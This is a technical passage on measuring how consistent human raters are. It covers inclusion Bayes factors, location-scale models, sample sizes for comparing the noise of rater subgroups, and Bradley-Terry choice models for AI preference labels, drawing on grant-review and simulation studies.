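| M7 | Mean and item variance | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| M8 | All three | 0.03 | 0.11 |

No single model stands out in either dataset, but the analyst may care about only one of the differences. An inclusion Bayes factor measures the evidence for that difference by comparing all the models that include it with all those that don't. Four models include a difference in residual variance (M2, M4, M6 and M8) and four do not, so the odds before seeing the data are even. The inclusion Bayes factor is therefore the total posterior probability of the first four models divided by that of the other four.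 For the NIH reviews it is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. Martinková and colleagues report 7.25 from the unrounded probabilities.

Estimates can also draw on all eight models through Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's estimate by that model's probability. The final interval then reflects uncertainty about which model is right as well as about the parameter values within each model.

The choice of model changes the result on the NIH data. Under M2, the estimated ICC is 0.04 higher for men's proposals than for women's (interval 0.02 to 0.06). Under M8, the model chosen under AIC, a common selection rule, the difference is −0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.05). An analyst who reported only one model could have reported either result. The averaged difference is 0.01 (interval −0.08 to 0.06).

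### Gender, career stage and a reversed ranking

The AIBS data are a weak basis for any conclusion because they cover only 72 proposals, 25 of them led by women, with three overall merit scores each. The averaged ICC was 0.40 for women's proposals and 0.35 for men's, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.08 to 0.30. A Bayes factor of 3.52 gave moderate evidence that the residual variances were equal.

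The NIH data contained reviewers' preliminary ratings of 574 female and 1,310 male investigators. Reviewers seemed to disagree more about the women than about the men. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference in residual variance was 7.25, which corresponds to an 88% probability of a difference, starting from even odds.

Martinková and colleagues then added the applicant's career stage (experienced or non-experienced). This gave 64 possible models, since each of the two characteristics could affect the mean and both variances. The Bayes factor for gender fell to 0.55, a probability of 35%, and the one for career stage was about $10^{17}$. The residual standard deviation of experienced applicants' scores was 0.78 times that of non-experienced applicants' scores (interval 0.74 to 0.83), while the ratio for gender was 0.98. The earlier result for gender, obtained without career stage, is what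 one would expect if a larger share of the women than of the men were non-experienced, since reviewers disagreed more about non-experienced applicants whatever their gender.

A Bayes factor of 0.55 is only weak evidence against a gender difference, and it depends on how large a difference the researchers expected in advance. It fell to 0.31 when they allowed for larger differences and was 0.96 when they expected only small ones, so the data are not enough to tell whether a small difference exists. The career-stage result hardly changed with these expectations.

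An analyst comparing raters could make the same mistake with almost any characteristic. Older raters might seem noisier than younger ones because more of them joined the project recently, or because they more often label on a phone. Adding those characteristics to the model shows whether age still predicts residual variance, though the analyst cannot adjust for characteristics that nobody recorded.

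The ICCs in the NIH data were much less stable than the residual variances. The next table gives the estimates for men, and those for women are nearly the same. The first two rows come from a model with a separate mean for each career stage, and the last two from a model with a single mean for all applicants.

| Means | Career stage | Item SD | Residual SD | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Non-experienced | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
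| Separate | Experienced | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Shared | Non-experienced | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Shared | Experienced | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

With separate means, reviews of experienced applicants look more reliable. With a shared mean, reviews of the non-experienced do.

The reversal arises because the model gives both groups the same mean. The non-experienced group's mean was 0.43 and the experienced group's was −0.13, but the estimated shared mean was −0.06, close to the experienced group's. Non-experienced applicants were therefore about 0.49 above the shared mean on average. The item effects have to absorb that gap, which adds roughly 0.49² = 0.24 to the non-experienced group's item variance. This raises the variance from 0.36 to 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.77, close to the reported 0.79. Nearly all of the difference between the groups is thus counted as item variance in the non-experienced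 group, which raises that group's ICC.

The residual standard deviations barely change because they depend on the spread of scores within a proposal, and a proposal's mean is the same for all its reviewers. Martinková and colleagues regard both ICCs as legitimate for different purposes. The version with separate means suits a panel that considers career stage when reading the scores, and the version with a shared mean suits one that goes by the scores alone. Comparing residual variances led to the same conclusion under both models about which group's ratings contain more noise, but comparing ICCs did not, so an analyst should compare residual variances first.

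### From the people rated to the raters

The groups in these studies are groups of applicants. Applied to preference data, the published model could show whether raters disagree more about medical answers than about recipes. It could not show whether older raters are noisier than younger ones, because the model assigns each proposal to one group, whereas raters from several groups can judge the same AI response. The model also has no term for the rater, so a reviewer's general harshness goes into the residual. This makes sense when most reviewers score only one proposal, but not when each rater labels hundreds of items.

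Martinková and colleagues note that the approach carries over to designs with more sources of error. For subgroups of raters, the score that rater $r$ in group $g$ gives to item $i$ could be written as

$$X_{ir} = \mu_g + a_i + d_{ig} + b_r + e_{ir}$$

with a residual standard deviation that depends on the rater:

$$e_{ir} \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{e,r}) \qquad \ln \sigma_{e,r} = \eta_g + t_r \qquad t_r \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

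The canteen from the first section, where older and younger diners score six soups, shows what each part does.

| Term | What it captures | In the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_g$ | The group's average score | Older diners give every soup ten points more |
| $a_i$ | How good everyone finds the item | The tomato soup is popular with all ages |
| $d_{ig}$ | The group's own view of the item | Older diners like the mild soups more than younger ones do |
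| $b_r$ | One rater's generosity | One diner never goes below 70 |
| $\eta_g$ | The typical scatter in the group | Younger diners score in a rush |
| $t_r$ | One rater's departure from that scatter | One younger diner takes great care |

The model now has a separate term for each of the three ways groups can differ. A group that rates higher has a larger $\mu_g$, and one that prefers different responses has its own pattern of $d_{ig}$. Only a difference in $\eta_g$ means that one group's ratings scatter more after accounting for the other two differences.

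The item, group-by-item and rater effects are random, with variances $\sigma^2_a$, $\sigma^2_{d,g}$ and $\sigma^2_{b,g}$. The last two variances can differ between groups. The item variance within a group is $\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{d,g}$, and the covariance between scores from different groups is $\sigma^2_a$, so the model doesn't allow the covariance to exceed either group's item variance. But if one group ranks the items exactly as the other does and uses half the scale, the covariance is larger than that group's item variance. An analyst who suspects this can instead give each group its own set of item effects and estimate the correlation between the two sets.

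Estimating the group-by-item term requires both groups to rate the same items, and at least some items need two or more raters from each group. If only one older diner tries each soup, there is no way to separate that diner's opinion from the opinion of older diners in general.

With only one round of ratings, $\eta_g$ combines individual taste and occasion noise. With repeated ratings, the analyst can split $e_{ir}$ into those two parts and let both depend on the group. The model also assumes numerical scores. Binary choices need different treatment because they have no scale of their own on which to measure a residual variance.

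The R package `brms` can fit a basic version with the formula `score ~ group + (1|item) + (1|item:group) + (1|rater)` for the mean and `sigma ~ group + (1|rater)` for the residual standard deviation, which uses a log link by default. This version gives both groups the same group-by-item and rater variances.

### When the group-by-item term is missing

Leaving out $d_{ig}$ can make a minority look noisy only because it disagrees with the majority.

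Suppose each item has many ratings, 80% from one group and 20% from another, and both groups have a residual variance of 300. The gap between the two groups' average scores for an item has a variance of 200 across items, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. A model without the group-by-item term estimates one effect per item for both groups, which will be close to the average of all the item's ratings. That average is a fifth of the way from the majority's average to the minority's. The majority's average therefore differs from the estimate by about a fifth of the gap, which adds 0.2² × 200 = 8 to the majority's apparent residual variance. The minority's average differs by about four fifths of the gap, which adds 0.8² × 200 = 128 to the minority's.

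The estimated variances are about 308 for the majority and 428 for the minority. In standard deviations, the minority appears 18% noisier, although its members are exactly as consistent as the majority's. The fitting procedure makes this slightly worse because it gives less weight to ratings it estimates to be noisy, which pulls the item effects still closer to the majority's view.

With equal group sizes, the model would overestimate each group's residual variance by 50. This would remove the false difference between groups but still understate a true difference in relative terms. If the true residual variances were 300 and 400, the model would estimate 350 and 450, and the noisier group's variance would appear 29% higher instead of 33%.

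Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, give the general rule. If the coefficients in the model for the mean are wrong by $\delta$, and the covariates have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the apparent residual variance is

$$\omega' = \omega + \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$$

The second term is never negative, so an error in the mean always adds to the apparent noise. The values of this term for the two groups are the 8 and the 128 above.

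Their simulations generated medical records for 200 patients with an average of 15 visits each, in which a patient's age affected both the average measurement and its variability. Leaving age out of the model for the mean biased the estimated effect of age on variability, while leaving it out of the model for variability made the estimated effect on the mean less precise without biasing it. Adding irrelevant covariates to both did little harm, apart from making the model more than 50% slower to fit. These were simulated patients, not raters, but the result is a reason to include the group-by-item term when in doubt.

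The same problem can affect individual raters. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024) give each rater a separate residual variance and look for clusters of raters with similar generosity and consistency. Their method needs no recorded rater characteristics because it infers the clusters from the ratings. It also produces an ICC for any pair of raters. In the earlier example, the item variance was 200 and the rater variance was 100. If half the raters have a residual variance of 150 and the other half 450, the ICC is 0.44 for two low-variance raters, 0.27 for two high-variance raters and 0.34 for a mixed pair. The usual ICC, based on the average residual variance, is 0.33.

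Each item in this model has a single true score. In a canteen where most people prefer mild soup, someone who reliably prefers spicy soup will often give ratings far from the true scores. The model will therefore assign that person a large residual variance, which Mignemi and Manolopoulou suggest interpreting as a sign of poor consistency. For preference labels, that interpretation is justified only if the raters broadly agree about what makes a response good.

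Recorded groups can also contain hidden camps. In earlier work on teachers' grades, Mignemi, Calcagnì and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis*, point out that a wide spread between teachers could come from two opposed camps, each in close agreement, or from a single group that grades erratically. They propose an index of how far apart the camps are. The simplest form of their model separates harsh camps from lenient ones, so it would miss two camps that are equally generous but like different things. A term for recorded groups would also miss them if the chilli lovers and the vegetarians were all recorded as "younger diners", and their disagreement would go into that group's residual.

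### Raters who differ within a group

The equation for $\ln \sigma_{e,r}$ comes from a family called mixed-effects location-scale models. "Location" is the mean and "scale" is the spread, and the analyst fits a regression for each. Hedeker and colleagues introduced these models in 2008 for repeated measurements of the same people, such as records of mood over several days. *Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed‐Effect Location‐Scale Models* sets out the standard form, in which covariates can change both how far apart people's averages lie and how much each person's own measurements vary. The equation for the variation in a person's own measurements also has a random term for the individual. Martinková and colleagues' model has no such term, so two proposals with the same characteristics always have the same residual variance.

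The closest template for modelling rater subgroups comes from survey research. Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie, in *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data*, asked whether some interviewers collect more variable answers than others. They linked 17,471 interviews from a large British household survey to a questionnaire that 303 of the interviewers had filled in about themselves. Their model let the residual variance of the answers depend on the interviewer's characteristics and on a random effect for each interviewer.

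Interviewers who had worked on other surveys collected more variable answers to both face-to-face questions in the study. On a question about whether neighbours get along, interviewers who believed that most surveys are carried out responsibly collected less variable answers. The interviewer characteristics that affected the mean answer often differed from those that affected the spread. For example, on a question about the chance that one's vote would matter, respondents gave higher answers to male interviewers, but the interviewer's gender had no clear effect on variability.

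Each interviewer had met different people, so some may have recorded more variable answers because they worked in more varied neighbourhoods. To check this, Brunton-Smith and colleagues ran the model on a question that respondents answered alone on paper. The differences between interviewers in the spread of answers almost vanished for that question, which suggests that the interviewers had caused most of the original differences. A comparison of raters can avoid this problem by having all the raters judge the same items.

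The interviewers whose respondents gave higher answers on average also collected more variable answers. Brunton-Smith and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the response scale. Answers have little room to vary when most of them lie near the bottom of a scale, and more room as the average moves towards the middle. The career-stage result in the NIH data shows a similar pattern. Experienced applicants had lower average scores, and both their item and residual standard deviations were smaller. The 0.78 ratio may partly reflect scores bunched near the end of the scale rather than greater agreement among reviewers. A subgroup of raters who call nearly every response excellent would look consistent for the same reason.

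The individual term $t_r$ matters because people differ so much in how consistent they are. In *Putting the individual into reliability*, Williams, Martin and Rast (2021) analysed reaction times from 121 people who each completed about 90 trials of a task in which they had to ignore misleading information. The standard deviation was 94 milliseconds for the most consistent person and 321 for the least, a more than elevenfold difference in variance. The conventional ICC was 0.21, but individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.51, and the 90% interval excluded 0.21 for just over half of the participants. Raters judging AI responses may differ less in consistency than these participants did in their reaction times.

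Including $t_r$ guards against treating 10,000 labels from a group as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence about that group. If only twenty people produced those labels, two careless raters could otherwise make the whole group look noisy.

It also shows how well a group difference predicts any one rater's reliability. Suppose the older raters' typical residual standard deviation is 0.78 times the younger raters', a difference as large as the career-stage effect, and that $\tau$ is 0.3. About two thirds of the raters in each group then have standard deviations between 26% below and 35% above their group's typical value. In a randomly chosen pair of one older and one younger rater, the younger rater would have the larger standard deviation only about 72% of the time. A developer who discounted every younger rater's labels would therefore discount the work of many careful raters.

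Williams and colleagues test for individual differences in residual variance before computing reliability. Their prior gives a 50% chance that everyone has the same variance, and the data then raise or lower that probability. Earlier location-scale studies, including one by Brunton-Smith and colleagues, compared models by a measure of fit that could not provide evidence for equal variances. A second version of the test estimates the probability that each person has the common variance. In the rater model, the first test is of whether $\tau$ is zero, and an analyst can test whether the $\eta_g$ are equal in the same way.

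### Estimating reliability stratum by stratum

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) takes a different approach, using generalizability theory in a conditional framework that repeats the whole analysis within each stratum of the data. The analyst first decides which scoring conditions count as interchangeable and estimates the variance components for the data as a whole. The analyst then defines the strata, re-estimates the components within each, and uses them to predict how many scoring conditions each stratum needs. Finally, the analyst checks those predictions against the available combinations of conditions.

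In Gui's example, 24 automated scoring systems each marked two essays by each of 300 learners of English. The systems combined six language models with four methods of turning a model's output into a mark. Gui sorted the essays into three strata by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the word choice is. The index of dependability, the absolute-agreement coefficient from the previous section, was 0.88 in the lowest stratum, 0.87 in the middle one and 0.84 in the highest. The drop from lowest to highest was 0.038, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.080. When Gui instead divided the essays into three equal groups by entropy alone, the drop was 0.029 and the interval just included zero.

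Even this small drop raised the number of scoring systems needed for a dependability of 0.80 from 12 in the two lower strata to 16 in the highest. The usual accuracy check would not have detected the drop, because the average gap between the systems' combined mark and the examiners' mark was almost the same in all three strata.

These strata are groups of essays, but an analyst could use groups of raters instead. The framework handles several sources of error at once and does not assume how the variances depend on group membership. But it estimates each component from only a fraction of the data, and comparing the coefficients has the same weakness as comparing separate ICCs, since one stratum may have lower dependability only because its essays differ less.

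The framework is more useful than a comparison of residual variances for planning how many raters to use. The two groups at the start of this section have the same residual variance of 300, so neither is noisier. But the item variance is 200 in the first group and 100 in the second, so a developer who wants average scores with a consistency of 0.80 for each group needs six raters per item in the first and twelve in the second.

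## How many raters and items a group comparison needs

Comparing how noisy two groups' ratings are takes much more data than comparing their averages, and many studies are too small even to compare averages. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design for human ratings at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology, used three workers and 100 items. With typical noise, a study of that size can reliably detect a difference between two systems' mean ratings only if it is at least about a fifth of the scale. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that distinguishing two models by their average error against human judgements took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

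### Eighty thousand simulated datasets

Martinková and colleagues tested their model on simulated data, so they knew the true variances. Each dataset held ratings of two groups of subjects, loosely based on applicants for teaching jobs. Each group had 25, 50, 100 or 200 subjects, with three or five ratings per subject. The two groups either had identical means and variances or differed in mean, item variance, residual variance, or some combination of these. Where a variance differed, it did so by a factor of 1.5. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of the 80 conditions.

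The table shows the results with three ratings per subject. The middle columns show how often the inclusion Bayes factor favoured a difference that existed. The last column shows how often the best-supported of the eight models was the true one.

| Subjects per group | Residual variance | Item variance | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 28% | 26% |
| 50 | 59% | 32% | 38% |
| 100 | 81% | 40% | 55% |
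| 200 | 97% | 54% | 70% |

"Favoured" only means the Bayes factor was above 1, which may be very weak evidence. Even by that standard, a study with 25 subjects per group would usually miss a 50% higher residual variance in one group. The 28% for item variance is worse than it looks, because at that size the Bayes factor also favoured a difference in about 20% of the datasets that had none.

In every condition, fewer than 0.6% of datasets gave strong evidence (a Bayes factor above 10) for the wrong answer. Small studies mostly gave weak evidence.

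The ICC estimates were also imprecise. With 25 subjects per group, the typical error in one group's ICC was 0.10, even after averaging over models. When only the residual variance differed, the true ICCs were 0.50 and 0.40, so the error was as large as the difference between the groups. With 200 subjects per group, the error fell to 0.04.

Royauté and Dochtermann, in *Comparing ecological and evolutionary variability within datasets*, ran a similar simulation for biologists who measure the same animals repeatedly in two environments. They used 20 to 200 animals per environment and measured each two to six times. When only the variance within animals (residual variance here) differed, they detected the difference more than 80% of the time, even in small samples. But their ICCs were 0.3 apart, a much larger gap than in the simulation above. When both variances differed, two measurements per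 animal never gave an 80% chance of identifying both differences. In one such case, reaching 80% required more than 120 animals per environment, with at least four measurements of each. None of the three statistical methods they compared was consistently better than the others, so changing the method is unlikely to make up for a small sample.

### Where these percentages come from

A simple approximation reproduces most of the simulation results. Three ratings of one subject give two degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information about scatter, because estimating the subject's average uses up the third. Twenty-five subjects rated three times each therefore give 50 degrees of freedom, and 200 give 400.

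O'Dea, Lagisz and colleagues (2018), in *Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades*, compared the spread of girls' and boys' marks using a formula in which the logarithm of a standard deviation contributes a sampling variance of 1/(2(*n* − 1)). The logarithm of a variance is twice as large, so its sampling variance is four times as large, or 2/(*n* − 1). With the degrees of freedom, $df$, in place of *n* − 1, the log ratio of two groups' residual variances has a standard error of about

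$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{df_1} + \frac{2}{df_2}}$$

The standard error of the log variance ratio is 0.28 with 50 degrees of freedom per group and 0.10 with 400. A variance ratio of 1.5 is a log ratio of 0.41, which is 1.4 standard errors with 50 degrees of freedom and 4.1 with 400. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a ratio this large about 30% of the time with 50 degrees of freedom per group and about 98% of the time with 400.

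The Bayes factor uses a slightly different threshold. Under the prior that Martinková and colleagues chose, it exceeds 1 when the estimate is more than about 1.7 standard errors from zero in the smaller study and 2.2 in the larger. The chances of reaching those thresholds are 40% and 97%, the same as in the simulation.

Item variance is harder to compare because each subject provides only one average, which still contains some rating noise. A similar calculation gives standard errors of about 0.59 with 25 subjects per group and 0.20 with 200. A study therefore needs roughly 200 subjects per group to compare item variances as precisely as it can compare residual variances with 50.

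The log of an estimated variance also has a small bias. It is too low by about 1/$df$ on average, so a group with 10 degrees of freedom will look roughly 10% less noisy than it is. The bias cancels when the groups are the same size, but otherwise it can make a small minority group look less noisy relative to the larger group. Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, recommend correcting for it in modest samples.

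### Why preference data need more raters

The simulation gave each rating an independent error, but in preference data, a few careless raters can make a whole group look noisy, however many labels they produce.

An extra term can account for this. Let $w^2$ be the variance between raters in the log of their residual variance, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the numbers of raters in the two groups. Then, approximately,

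$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{df_1} + \frac{2}{df_2} + w^2\left(\frac{1}{R_1} + \frac{1}{R_2}\right)}$$

More labels shrink the first two terms but do not change the last one. With $w$ = 0.6 and 20 raters per group, the last term alone gives a standard error of 0.19, however many items the raters label. A log ratio of 0.41 is then about 2.1 standard errors, so a 5% test has at best a 57% chance of detecting it.

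The value of 0.6 matches the example in the previous section, where the log standard deviation varied between raters by 0.3. It is also plausible for reaction times. If log variances follow a normal distribution, the elevenfold range that Williams and colleagues found among 121 people suggests a $w$ of roughly 0.5, and the range of more than twentyfold in a second set of 47 people suggests about 0.7. Preference raters may vary more or less, so a project should estimate $w$ from a pilot study.

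The next table shows about how many raters each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a variance ratio of 1.5. It assumes that $w$ is 0.6, that both groups score the same 50 items, and that the analysis estimates a separate average for each group on every item.

| Labels per rater | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 580 |
| 20 | 46 | 920 |
| 50 | 39 | 1,950 |

With 58 raters per group labeling ten items each, a study gets about as much information about the group difference as with 39 per group labeling fifty each, using less than a third of the labels. Even if each rater could label unlimited items, each group would need 35 raters to provide that much information.

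Other studies also find that power depends on the number of people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) used 100 documents, kept three judgements per summary, and varied only the number of annotators. The power to detect a difference between systems dropped sharply with few annotators. In *The Power to Detect and Predict Individual Differences in Intra-Individual Variability*, Walters found that power in location-scale models rises with both the number of people and the number of occasions.

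Power also depends on how evenly the raters share the labeling. Suppose two of a group's 20 raters produce half its labels and the other 18 share the rest equally. If the analyst pools the labels, the group's estimate is as uncertain as one from about seven equally active raters. A model with a term for each rater's noise reduces this problem by giving the two prolific raters less influence.

Smaller differences quickly become impractical to detect. In data on more than 1.6 million students, O'Dea and colleagues found that, relative to the average mark, girls' marks were about 11% less variable than boys'. A study would need at least 109 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in residual standard deviation.

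### Which items each group sees

Some responses are harder to judge than others, so two identical groups can look different if one is assigned more of the hard items. Suppose the residual variance is 450 on contentious items and 150 on straightforward ones, regardless of who rates them. If 70% of the older raters' items are contentious and 30% of the younger raters' are, the average residual variances are 360 and 240. The older raters' variance is 1.5 times as large, although the groups would be equally consistent on the same items.

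Rater groups can easily end up labeling different items. A company may send medical questions to experts and jokes to everyone else, or give difficult items to raters with a good record. The simplest remedy is to draw one set of items and assign them at random, so that every item receives the same number of labels from each group. When the data already exist, an analyst can restrict the comparison to items that both groups rated, or let the residual variance depend on the item as well as the rater. Neither solution works if the groups have no items in common.

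The number of items matters too, because a noise difference may be large for some items and absent for others. For example, older raters might be less consistent on computer code but not on recipes. If the log ratio between the groups varies across items with a standard deviation of $v$, this variation adds roughly $v^2/I$ to the squared standard error of a study with $I$ shared items. With $v$ = 0.5, ten items add 0.025, more than the 0.018 from having 40 raters per group, while 100 items add only 0.0025. A study of ten carefully chosen prompts therefore provides little evidence about preference labels in general, even with hundreds of raters.

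### Several subgroups at once

*GRASP* (2023), a framework for testing whether groups of raters differ, defines a subgroup as all the raters who meet some condition on their recorded characteristics. Combining several characteristics can leave few raters in each subgroup. Two genders, three age bands and four countries make 24 combinations, so a study with 120 raters would average five per combination.

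With $w$ = 0.6 and five raters per combination, the standard error of any comparison between two combinations is at least 0.38. One combination would have to appear about 2.1 times as noisy as the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true ratio is 1.5, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it. There are 276 possible pairs, and about 14 would appear significant by chance if no groups differed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 276 to correct for this would raise the ratio needed for significance to about 4.

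A single model of the residual variance, with separate effects for gender, age and country, is usually better. The comparison between genders then uses 60 raters on each side, which lowers the minimum standard error to 0.11. Particular combinations, such as young women in one country, can still have their own random effects, which stay close to zero unless the data support them. To test whether group membership matters at all, an analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. The shuffling should move whole raters between groups, because moving individual preference labels would hide the differences between raters.

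Bayesian analyses also need to allow for multiple comparisons. An analyst who tests ten characteristics and gives each an even chance of affecting the noise is assuming a 99.9% chance that at least one of them does. Williams and colleagues recommend lowering the prior probabilities in such cases. A prior of about 7% for each characteristic gives an even chance that none of the ten matters. A Bayes factor of 7.25, the value for gender in the NIH grant reviews before the model included career stage, would raise a 7% prior to 34% and a 50% prior to 88%.

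Testing a specific prediction also reduces the number of comparisons. *Default Bayes Factors for Testing the (In)equality of Several Population Variances* (Dablander, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can test, for example, whether two age bands are equally noisy and both noisier than two others. The analyst should choose the prediction before looking at the data.

### Showing that any difference is small

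A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. With 20 raters per group and a standard error of 0.19 for the log variance ratio, even an estimated log ratio of exactly zero gives a 95% interval for the variance ratio of about 0.69 to 1.45. One group could be over 40% noisier than the other without the study detecting it.

Under a common rule, two groups count as about equally consistent if the 90% interval lies entirely within limits the analyst chose in advance. If the groups are in fact equal, the analyst needs at least 38 raters per group for an 80% chance of meeting this rule when the limit is a variance ratio of 1.5, and at least 124 when it is 1.25. Both figures assume that $w$ is 0.6 and that labels are unlimited.

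Bayes factors can support equality directly, but a small study limits how strong that support can be. Let $s$ be the standard error of the log ratio of the two standard deviations, which is half the standard error for variances, and let $q$ be the standard deviation of the prior for that log ratio. When the groups' estimates are identical, the Bayes factor in favour of equality reaches its maximum, which is approximately

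$$BF_{\max} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{q^2}{s^2}}$$

Martinková and colleagues mainly used $q$ = 0.5. With that prior, the 72 AIBS grant proposals could give a Bayes factor of at most about 4.2 in favor of equal residual variances. The actual value of 3.52 is therefore low more because the study was small than because of any sign of a difference.

The maximum also depends heavily on the prior. With 20 raters per group and identical estimates, it is 2.8 for $q$ = 0.25, 5.4 for $q$ = 0.5 and 10.6 for $q$ = 1, so the same data would count as weak, moderate or strong evidence for equality. Finding no difference is informative under $q$ = 1 because that prior gives large differences more weight, whereas $q$ = 0.25 puts most of the weight on differences that such a study could easily miss. A variance ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a log ratio of standard deviations of only 0.2, so even $q$ = 0.5 allows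 for much larger differences than most comparisons of raters would need to detect. An analyst should report results for several priors and explain which sizes of difference are plausible under each.

Developers also rarely need to know whether two groups' labels are exactly equal in reliability. Dablander and colleagues let the null hypothesis cover a range of values close to equality, so the Bayes factor can measure the evidence that any difference is small. Their tests compare variances between independent samples, so an analyst of preference labels would have to apply the same idea within a model that includes differences between raters. Royauté and Dochtermann recommend reporting the full model's estimate of the difference and its uncertainty, not only whether the difference is significant.

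### A recommended design

For a variance ratio of 1.5, a reasonable starting point is 60 raters per group and 100 shared items. Each rater scores 40 items, assigned at random so that every item gets 24 scores from each group. With $w$ = 0.6 and $v$ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.13, which gives an 89% chance of detecting the difference. If 24 raters per group each scored all 100 items, the number of labels would be the same, but the chance would fall to about 59%.

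Each rater should also score 10 of the 40 items again, after a gap long enough to forget the first scores. The repeats separate occasion noise from taste and can also increase power. Suppose taste variance is 150 in both groups, but occasion noise is 150 in one and 225 in the other. The total residual variances are 300 and 375, a ratio of only 1.25, so the first round of scores has about a 42% chance of revealing a difference. The differences between raters' first and second scores isolate occasion noise, where the ratio is 1.5. With 600 repeat scores per group, the chance of detecting that difference is about 80%, if raters vary as much in occasion noise as in total residual variance.

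These figures are approximations for numerical scores and depend on guesses about $w$ and $v$. After a pilot study, an analyst can improve them by simulating the full study with the estimated variances. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) offers a simpler way to choose the number of raters per item. It draws random sets of three, four, five or more raters for each item, 100 times for each set size, and checks when the agreement score stops varying much. This procedure doesn't test whether a study could detect a difference between two groups. To test that, an analyst should repeatedly draw raters at random from each group, keep all of each rater's labels, and recalculate the variance ratio each time.

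Some groups are too small for any one project to recruit 60 raters from them. Lacza and colleagues advise researchers to publish each group's mean, standard deviation and sample size so that others can combine several studies. For preference labels, the most useful figures to publish would be each rater's residual standard deviation and number of labels, since the number of raters usually limits the comparison.

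## Reliability in choices between two responses

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to numerical scores, but most preference labels are choices between two responses. A choice gives less information about noise than a score does, and it has no unit for measuring it.

### What a yes-or-no label records

Each label is 1 if the rater chooses response A and 0 if the rater chooses response B. If a share $p$ of a group chooses A, the group's labels for that pair have mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The mean therefore determines the variance, which is not true of numerical scores. If 90% of older raters and 60% of younger raters choose A, the variances are 0.09 and 0.24. A model built for numerical scores would treat the younger raters as more than twice as noisy, although the labels show only that they split more evenly on this pair.

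When raters choose between two responses, their generosity applies to both and cancels out. The rater effect instead reflects a rater's tendency to pick the response that comes first or the one that comes second.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward $r$ and makes the choice depend on the gap between the two rewards. Many researchers add a rationality parameter, $b$, which sets how closely choices follow that gap:

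$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(r_A - r_B)}}$$

| Reward gap | Choose A when b = 1 | Choose A when b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

A rater with a $b$ of zero is equally likely to pick either response, and one with a very high $b$ almost always picks the response with the higher reward. A negative $b$ means the rater usually picks the one with the lower reward.

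The formula follows from assuming that the rater forms an impression of each response, equal to its reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the better impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. The standard deviation of that difference is about 1.81/$b$, so halving $b$ doubles the standard deviation. In this sense, $b$ is the counterpart of the residual standard deviation in the models for scores.

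However, the labels record only which impression was better, so they determine the product of $b$ and the gap but not either one separately. Logistic regression software therefore fixes the error variance at 3.29 for everyone. If one group's errors have twice the standard deviation of the others', its estimated item variance is a quarter as large, say 1 rather than 4, and its ICC falls from 0.55 to 0.23. A group whose errors were no larger than the others' but whose preferences were weaker would produce the same figures.

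A habit of favoring one position can also look like noise. Suppose a rater has a $b$ of 1 but favors the first response as much as if its reward were 2 higher. On pairs with a gap of 1, the rater picks the better response 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, or 61% overall. A model without a term for position would estimate $b$ at 0.45. The same habit makes the rater look more consistent when a pair is repeated in the same order, so repeats should swap the order.

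### One parameter for everyone, or one for each rater

Giving every rater the same $b$ adds nothing to the model, because doubling $b$ and halving all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so developers set it to 1.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give each rater a separate $b$ and prove how much choices can reveal about it. The log-odds of choosing the better response equal $b$ times the gap. If two raters judge the same pair and share the same rewards, the gap cancels in the ratio of their log-odds. For example, if one rater chooses the better response 73% of the time and the other 62%, their log-odds are about 1 and 0.5, so the first rater's $b$ is about twice the second's. The analyst can't calculate either $b$ without knowing the gap.

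In a test on two simulated raters with $b$ values of 0.01 and 1, the procedure had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rater who chooses at random from a fairly good one. But real groups are likely to differ by much less, and the simulated raters were designed to have the same rewards.

Using one number per rater assumes that a person is equally reliable on every subject. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead give each rater a separate $b$ for each category of prompt, so an economist could have a high $b$ on petrol prices and a low one on jazz. With 1,500 raters and ten categories, this model would have 15,000 such parameters, and few datasets contain enough labels per rater to estimate so many. Their main theory assumes that the values of $b$ are already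 known.

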